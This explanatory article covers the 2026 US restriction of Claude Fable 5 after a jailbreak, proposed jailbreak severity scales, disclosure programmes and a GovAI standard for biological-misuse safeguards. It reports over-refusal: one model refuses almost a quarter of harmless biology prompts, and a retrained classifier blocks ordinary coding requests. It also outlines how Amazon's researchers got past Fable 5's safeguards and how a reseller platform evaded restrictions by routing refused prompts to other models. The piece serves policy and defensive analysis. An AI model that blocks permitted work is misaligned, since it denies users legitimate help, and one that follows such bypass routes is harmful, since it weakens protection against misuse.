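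## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in response to a single jailbreak. It had never before restricted a frontier AI model that was already on sale. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to measure its severity. Refusal rates, hours of testing and counts of universal jailbreaks describe a model's safeguards as a whole, but officials had to decide how to respond to one technique.

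### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

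Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

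On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

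Lutnick relied on two export-control powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that treating access to a model as an export is novel. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

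Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

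The episode also affected OpenAI, which, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. In his public statement, which Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes in full, he said the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation, but developers may not feel free to decline after seeing a competitor lose its newest product in an afternoon.

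### What the government, Anthropic and outside researchers said

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to concerns about the release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the flaw instead of dismissing it as isolated. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused and that the government had then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). Politico's sources, whom IAPP quotes, said officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns.

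An official also told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because, in the administration's view, those models didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Anthropic and the government had other disputes, which even a perfect measure of the jailbreak's severity would not have resolved. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse planned under the executive order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the release. By then Anthropic had given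 access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 on a list the administration had approved.

Anthropic called the technique a narrow potential jailbreak and said that if the government recalled models from every company over such jailbreaks, almost all new releases would halt. It later tested whether weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results with Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

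Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave the most detailed outside account after Anthropic sent her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and argues that a model that couldn't do it would be worse at fixing bugs. According to Fortune (2026), she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

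Moussouris has strong credentials, including a seat on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about the harm to defenders than about the jailbreak.

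These accounts disagree even about whether this was a jailbreak. Moussouris says it wasn't a bypass. Anthropic accepts that the technique got past a safeguard, but says it gave access only to routine defensive work. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The most important open question for judging the danger is what the technique would have produced on harder software. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which is sensible because testers can check the answers. But weaker models can find such flaws too, so the test can't show whether the bypass unlocks only easy flaws or everything the model can find. To find out, a tester would apply the technique to software containing flaws that only Mythos 5 had found. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparison in its post covers only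 the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Officials therefore seem to have based their judgment on what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic based its judgment on what the jailbreak had been shown to unlock. Anthropic's evidence was better because the company had at least run a comparison that others could repeat. The government published no technical analysis with the directive, and 90 minutes seems too short for either side to have produced one.

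### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor depends on how the company sets its classifiers. It deliberately makes them block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and the company blocks everything from 70 up. A request for help breaking into a bank's computers scores 80 and is blocked. If an attacker finds a rewording that lowers the score by 30 points, the request scores 50 and gets through. If the company instead blocks everything from 40 up, the reworded request is still blocked. The rewording then works only for requests that would otherwise score from 40 to 69, which the company blocks out of caution. However, honest users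 whose requests score in that range can't get answers either.

With a wide margin, a successful jailbreak may give the attacker very little. Anthropic describes three degrees of success. A minor jailbreak gets into the margin but does not reach the dangerous requests behind it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

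Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5, but that jailbreak may have covered too few tasks to meet Anthropic's definition of universal.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, with four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
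|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
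| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities | Allow; blocks are likely to be false positives |

Finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belongs in the third row, since other models could find them, and repairing known ones belongs in the fourth. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place. Anthropic calls this code routine defensive work, but it also lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests of the repairs. A script that triggers a flaw can be used to attack a system or to test a repair, and a classifier with access only to the conversation may be unable to determine which the user intends.

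The second and third rows also depend on what other companies' models can do. When a competitor releases a model that finds harder vulnerabilities, requests to find those vulnerabilities move from high-risk to low-risk, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. Someone therefore has to keep testing other models to know which requests are high-risk.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic got the suspension of Fable 5 lifted by training an improved classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware describes the fix that ended the 18-day standoff as a single filter tuned to one technique.

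Anthropic trained the classifier on the same behaviour it tested, so a high score is the minimum to expect. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants of the technique. Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts the percentage is based on.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic discloses this increase but doesn't quantify it, although coding is one of the model's main uses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives an example of such over-blocking. Its writer was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when a classifier interrupted and moved him to Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over blocked requests.

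Someone who tries Amazon's technique on Fable 5 now gets an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the fix has mainly inconvenienced honest programmers. The fix protects people only if the technique could have unlocked something more, as the government feared.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before the department lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department restricted the model. CAISI's judgement would be more useful to outsiders if CAISI itself published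 it, with details of the tests.

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer can currently meet that standard. Resilient Cyber also cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't establish how long a jailbreak takes to find or what it unlocks, and developers can do a great deal about both. A government that wants to act on jailbreaks without banning every model therefore has to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

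### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In response, Anthropic has been developing a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels, which run from CJS-0, for jailbreaks that are worth recording but add no danger, up to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

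An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models do as well | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
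| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is it to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor can raise that level, for instance because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix will be available soon, but can't lower it.

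Stopping at zero makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't add to the danger. Adding the other scores is more debatable. On a scale where each level is several times worse than the last, addition works if one extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and each point doubles the danger. A public, easy and very broad jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts might score 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 9. The first would then be 2⁴, or 16, times as dangerous, which could be right while the second stays secret. If somebody posts the second online, its discoverability rises to 4 and both score 13. A rating can therefore become badly outdated in a day, so the developer needs to keep checking it.

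The rule against lowering a score stops a company from computing a high severity level and then explaining it away. But the company also assigns the four scores, so it can still make a jailbreak look harmless by scoring capability gain at zero. A second team, preferably from outside the company, should score capability gain independently.

The draft also gives little detail on what a developer must do at each level. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Deadlines for the middle levels would matter more often, since developers want to fix a jailbreak before anyone uses it to cause that kind of damage.

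### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic shows how capability gain changes over time by imagining a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many programs contain, became public in December 2021.

In December 2021, by assumption, no other tool or model can find the flaw. An attacker with the jailbroken model would have a way into systems that nobody knew to defend, so capability gain is high. The other scores depend on the jailbreak technique. If it lets the model find only this one flaw, breadth is zero, but if it also lets the model find similar flaws in other programs, breadth is higher. If it works on the first try, ease of weaponisation is high. If a trusted researcher has told only the developer about it, discoverability is zero. The assessor then adds the scores and can raise the resulting level, because the listed reasons for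 raising it include a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

In the present-day version, the model does the same thing as before, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so finding it gives an attacker nothing new. Capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The example illustrates the rule clearly, but it also shows how the rule could fail. A jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell might also let it find an equally serious unknown flaw. An assessor who has seen the jailbreak used only on Log4Shell would rate it CJS-0 and might not look further. Amazon's report raised the same problem, because its researchers had used known and planted flaws. If Anthropic's description of the report is correct, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would have been rated CJS-0.

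Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute over its own model, so it had an interest in a scale that would have supported its side. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and the UK institute and most frameworks also treat comparison with existing tools as central to uplift. Much of the concern would go away if assessors had to try a technique on tasks that weaker models can't do before scoring its capability gain at zero.

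A moving baseline also shares a weakness with OpenAI's rival-release clause. Every poorly protected model on the market counts as a tool attackers already have, so it lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in better protected models. If capabilities spread quickly enough, jailbreaks could be rated less and less severe while attacks became more common.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have issued a revision of the draft since July. In August, two critics of the current reporting system still described a shared framework as only beginning to emerge and urged other developers to join. No other developer seems to have announced that it rates its own jailbreaks on the scale, and OpenAI and xAI aren't among the partners Anthropic names.

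### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three resemble Anthropic's. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the extracted material is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere, which is close to capability gain. "Universality" corresponds to breadth but also includes whether the jailbreak works in several domains, such as biology and cybersecurity. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, so it combines discoverability with part of ease of weaponisation.

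The fourth, "depth", is missing from Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, for a whole conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. This matters a great deal for cyberattacks, because a jailbreak that lasts through hundreds of steps could let the model do most of the work that an attacker with only one paragraph of help would still have to do. An assessor could count some of this under capability gain, but a separate score would make it harder to overlook.

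CNAS would also give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise public disclosure. Depending on the rating, the response could range from a patch to identity checks for users to cutting off public access. In June, Anthropic had to run the comparison with other models itself, and the government had little reason to trust the result. Under CNAS's process, officials would have had their own result. But the process has no scoring formula, so two teams of assessors could agree on all four axes and still disagree about the response.

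0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does give a formula. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores each technique from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

The first two terms, which make up 40% of the score, cover how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects. The other two cover how easily it transfers to other subjects and how dangerous its results are. In some cases, this gives almost the opposite result to Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak that works on every leading model scores highly with 0DIN because it affects so many vendors. An assessor using CJS might give the same jailbreak a low rating for one model because the attacker could get the same help from the others. The two scores are not interchangeable, since 0DIN's suits a bounty programme that wants to find widespread flaws and CJS suits a developer that wants to know how much its own model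 adds to the danger.

Resilient Cyber's objection applies to all these schemes, because none of their axes covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions. CVSS similarly doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it, but organisations used it for years to decide which flaws to fix first. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced it for that purpose with a decision method that uses such facts.

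The writer also doubts that the companies being assessed should own the scale. He would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He discloses that he is a founding member of that project, but his argument applies to any owner that doesn't sell the models.

All these schemes rate individual jailbreaks, so none shows which developer has better safeguards. A company that nobody attacks will have no severe jailbreaks to report. For a fair comparison, the same testers would need to spend the same effort on each developer's safeguards and count the jailbreaks they found at each severity level. Severity ratings would still improve published evidence. If Anthropic's Risk Reports listed the rating of each confirmed jailbreak and the time it took to fix, readers could see whether serious ones were becoming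 rarer.

### How outsiders report jailbreaks

A severity rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Amazon owns a large share of Anthropic and could tell it directly, but most researchers have no such connection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outsiders often have no safe way to report what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and publishes the leaderboard described in the previous section. FAR.AI could gain work and influence from the changes they propose, but it also has more experience of reporting jailbreaks than almost anyone else.

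They identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks that extract help with biological and similar weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades the submission against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

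These terms can prevent other companies from learning about a serious flaw that their models share. If one jailbreak works on models from three developers, a participant who reports it to the first may not be free to warn the other two. The agreements also limit what governments and the public can learn about how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them. A researcher who refuses to sign has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, and may also worry that testing for one breaks the company's usage rules.

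Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, launched after the suspension, works differently. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because of outside pressure, not the nature of the risk. The timing makes that plausible, though security researchers also have decades of practice in publishing flaws responsibly, and the details of a biological-weapons jailbreak remain dangerous for longer.

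Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method used to get it. Users receive no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it evidence of a universal jailbreak, including answers about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, but the finding was about as serious as any a researcher could report.

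### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they fix it, because attackers could use a published technique in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object only to companies staying silent after the fix.

Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so an individual report is less useful than it would be for ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, since it took less than three weeks. But the repair dealt with one technique and made the model less useful for ordinary programming, which may be the kind of difficulty Google has in mind.

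Developers may also have less creditable motives. A written report of a jailbreak could help someone who sues the developer for negligence, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge the jailbreak. Developers also like to announce that their models have withstood testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

Secrecy also carries risks, because researchers who dislike the terms may post their jailbreaks online or sell them. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

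### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements should also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover both cyber and weapons. Finally, companies should routinely share jailbreaks and defences with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already have a mechanism for sharing information about threats, but xAI isn't a member.

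They propose an independent clearinghouse as a longer-term measure. It would take reports from researchers whose identity it had checked, grade them against one set of criteria and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could claim credit and a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Developers decide whether to release such figures, apart from the incident reports that some laws now require.

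The precedent for reporting flaws in AI systems is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to take part.

Software disclosure is an imperfect guide for jailbreaks, though. A good patch usually removes a flaw, so publishing the details afterwards does limited harm to people who have installed it. A retrained classifier may block the reported jailbreak but miss a close variant, so even an old description can help an attacker. The proposal to publish only general descriptions therefore suits jailbreaks better than full disclosure.

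Deadlines are also harder to set when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose three companies fix it within a month and a fourth does nothing. If the clearinghouse publishes the jailbreak after three months, it exposes the fourth company's model, but if it waits, that company has no reason to hurry. The clearinghouse could announce that the fourth company had missed the deadline without revealing anything about the method. It would also hold working jailbreaks for most of the world's leading models, so it would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

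Amazon itself told Anthropic about its finding in June, so a clearinghouse wasn't needed for that. But one could have helped by testing the technique on other companies' models, and on software that weaker models couldn't break, before anyone had to decide whether to suspend Fable 5. These tests would probably have taken days, and in the meantime officials would have had to either accept the risk of leaving the model online or ask Anthropic for a short pause.

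## GovAI's proposed standard for safeguards against biological misuse

When officials had to respond to the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, they had no agreed way to judge the model's safeguards, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes their response as improvised. A 2026 technical report from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to judge safeguards against biological misuse. It makes seven recommendations that developers could act on now and outlines a framework that could later become a full standard. The report has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review, and it represents its authors' views rather than GovAI's.

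The recommendations fall under four principles. The entries in the last column are invented, and all describe one imaginary model.

| Principle | What the developer would publish | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false positives | "Public chat, 1 March: refused 99% of highest-risk and 95% of dual-use requests; worst category 71%; refused 6% of harmless requests." |
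| Comparability | How easily testers get past the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do | "Experts found a universal jailbreak after 60 hours. Using it, the model scored 48% on a virology test, compared with 55% without safeguards." |
| Deployment environment | Whether safeguards are adequate in each major configuration | "Programming interface: jailbroken in 15 hours, below our 40-hour minimum. Release postponed." |
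| Change over time | How requirements rise as the model gives more help within one capability tier | "The minimum is 40 hours if the unguarded model scores below 60% on the virology test, and 100 hours otherwise." |
| Change over time | How the developer reassesses safeguards after new findings | "9 April: outsider reported a new jailbreak. Patched in two days; a repeat search took 70 hours." |
| Scientific use | What trusted access it offers to vetted researchers | "412 researchers at 63 institutions; median approval time 12 days." |
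| Scientific use | What oversight makes up for any restrictions it relaxes | "Dual-use filters off. We log every session and review alerts within two hours. Three accounts suspended." |

### Results that readers can compare

A model can refuse almost nothing on one biology topic without this being apparent from its refusal rate for biology as a whole. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found such a topic when they tested 52 models from ten developers. Their benchmark, built at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is close to what GovAI proposes. It has 249 highest-risk prompts that models should refuse to answer for members of the public, 149 dual-use prompts that they could answer for verified scientists, and 144 harmless prompts, some of them borderline.

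Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the first two sets, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The four models that refused most often each refused more than 94%. But on one topic these four answered up to 83% of the prompts, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. If a developer published only its overall refusal rate, its safeguards would look strong despite such a gap.

Sonnet 4.6 also had a high false-positive rate, refusing almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, while most models refused under 2%. Its mistakes were mainly on questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so a student asking about ordinary cell biology would rarely notice them, though a biosecurity researcher might do so every day.

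Marshall and colleagues asked each question plainly, in a single message, and tried no jailbreaks, so GovAI also wants standard reporting of robustness. Part of this is the effort needed to get past the safeguards, which the UK institute and FAR.AI also measure in their tests. The other part is how well the model performs afterwards. This is reported less often but is very useful, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, for instance by forcing it to write in code. In the invented entry, the jailbroken model scores 48% and the unguarded one 55%, so the attacker loses little performance. If the jailbroken model had scored 20%, the same 60-hour search would have gained the attacker much less.

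### One model, three configurations

GovAI wants developers to report adequacy for each major deployment configuration because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and for different users. The imaginary developer offers its model in three ways:

| | Public chat | Programming interface | Vetted-researcher programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk requests refused | 99% | 97% | 98% |
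| Dual-use requests refused | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak for highest-risk requests | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Whom the developer can identify | An email address | The business that pays, but not its users | Each researcher and institution |
| Typical time from alert to suspension | 1 day | 5 days | 2 hours |

If 80% of traffic comes through the chat service, 19% through the programming interface and 1% from researchers, the model refuses 93% of dual-use requests on average. This average doesn't describe any of the three configurations. An attacker can choose the programming interface, where finding a jailbreak takes a quarter as long as in the chat service. The average is also no use for judging the researcher programme, which deliberately answers most dual-use requests. The programme's safety depends on vetting and monitoring,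 which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

The programming interface is the hardest of the three to assess, because other businesses build products on it. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic then found that the request came through an intermediary platform that bypassed its regional restrictions and forwarded prompts to more permissive models when Claude rejected them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access with new identities. A report on this configuration should therefore cover how the developer controls resellers as well as how often the model refuses.

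A business that builds on someone else's model may also take credit for safeguards it didn't add. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested six configurations of biology assistants, and two passed a rule for telling risky requests from legitimate ones. Both passed because of the underlying Claude Opus model rather than safeguards added downstream. A business that switched models could therefore lose this protection without changing its own filters. Each entry should list which company supplies each safeguard.

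The word "major" could create a loophole. Anthropic ran 133 million contractor conversations without its biological-weapons classifiers, and a developer might not count contractor access as a deployment configuration. It would be safer to list every configuration in which any standard safeguard is off, including configurations that few people use.

### Safeguards that change over time

Capability tiers are wide. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that barely reaches the High threshold has the same label as one that falls just short of Critical, though the second could help an attacker far more. GovAI recommends that developers specify how safeguard requirements rise within a tier. In the invented entry, withstanding 60 hours of searching is enough for the current chat service, but a successor that scored 65% on the virology test would need to withstand 100 hours. The developer would know this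 before training the successor and could start work on the safeguards early.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, only weeks after the first run:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
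| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Google had begun blocking requests before they reached Gemini, and the model's answers to harmless prompts hardly changed, so better protection doesn't have to inconvenience scientists. The drops for Grok and GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret because their developers may have loosened the safeguards deliberately or weakened them by accident. A launch-day system card wouldn't show either change. Developers should therefore date every result and publish a new one when they change a safeguard, even if nobody has reported a jailbreak.

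### Trusted access for researchers

As models become more useful to science, refusing dual-use questions from all users does more harm to legitimate work. GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised a new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to their models, as part of support worth up to £200 million, according to a UK government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a similar arrangement for specialised biology software. They point out that managed access also gives the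 provider a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, which an anonymous service lacks.

The main difficulty is deciding whom to trust. Marshall and colleagues warn that researchers may share logins, that impostors may fake credentials, and that an identity check doesn't reveal intentions. In the chikungunya case, for example, the grant application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The researchers might have passed a check that they were real scientists and gained access.

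A vetted programme has far fewer users than a public service, so it may admit far fewer attackers. But an attacker who gets in is probably a trained biologist with a laboratory, and can do more with each answer than a novice could. The developer should therefore publish what its monitoring of the programme has caught and how it tests that monitoring. Readers can learn little about either from a count of approved institutions. The developer should also publish how many applicants it rejects and how long approval takes, because a programme that admits only famous universities does little for a public-health laboratory in a poorer country.

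### Safeguard levels

According to GovAI, today's evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and don't fully cover others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Its preliminary framework lists the questions evaluators would have to answer about the other safeguards. It also sketches how the results could be combined into "safeguard levels", which would help evaluators judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker.

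Matching levels to attackers makes sense because different attackers respond to different defences. RAND (2026) notes that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone attacker with few resources, while a well-funded group is more likely to be put off by higher costs or the risk of getting caught. Protection against well-funded groups therefore depends heavily on detection, which a higher refusal rate can't fully replace.

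How the parts are combined matters a great deal. The following scheme is invented, not GovAI's. Evaluators score each layer by the most capable attacker it would stop on its own: 0 for nobody, 1 for a casual user, 2 for a persistent novice, 3 for a skilled individual and 4 for a well-funded group. The simplest composite is the average. A better one looks at each route an attacker could take, finds the strongest layer on that route, and sets the level by the least protected route:

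Level = lowest value, across all routes, of the highest layer score on that route

| Configuration | Refusals and classifiers | Access controls | Monitoring | Average | Level by weakest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Programming interface | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Researcher programme | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

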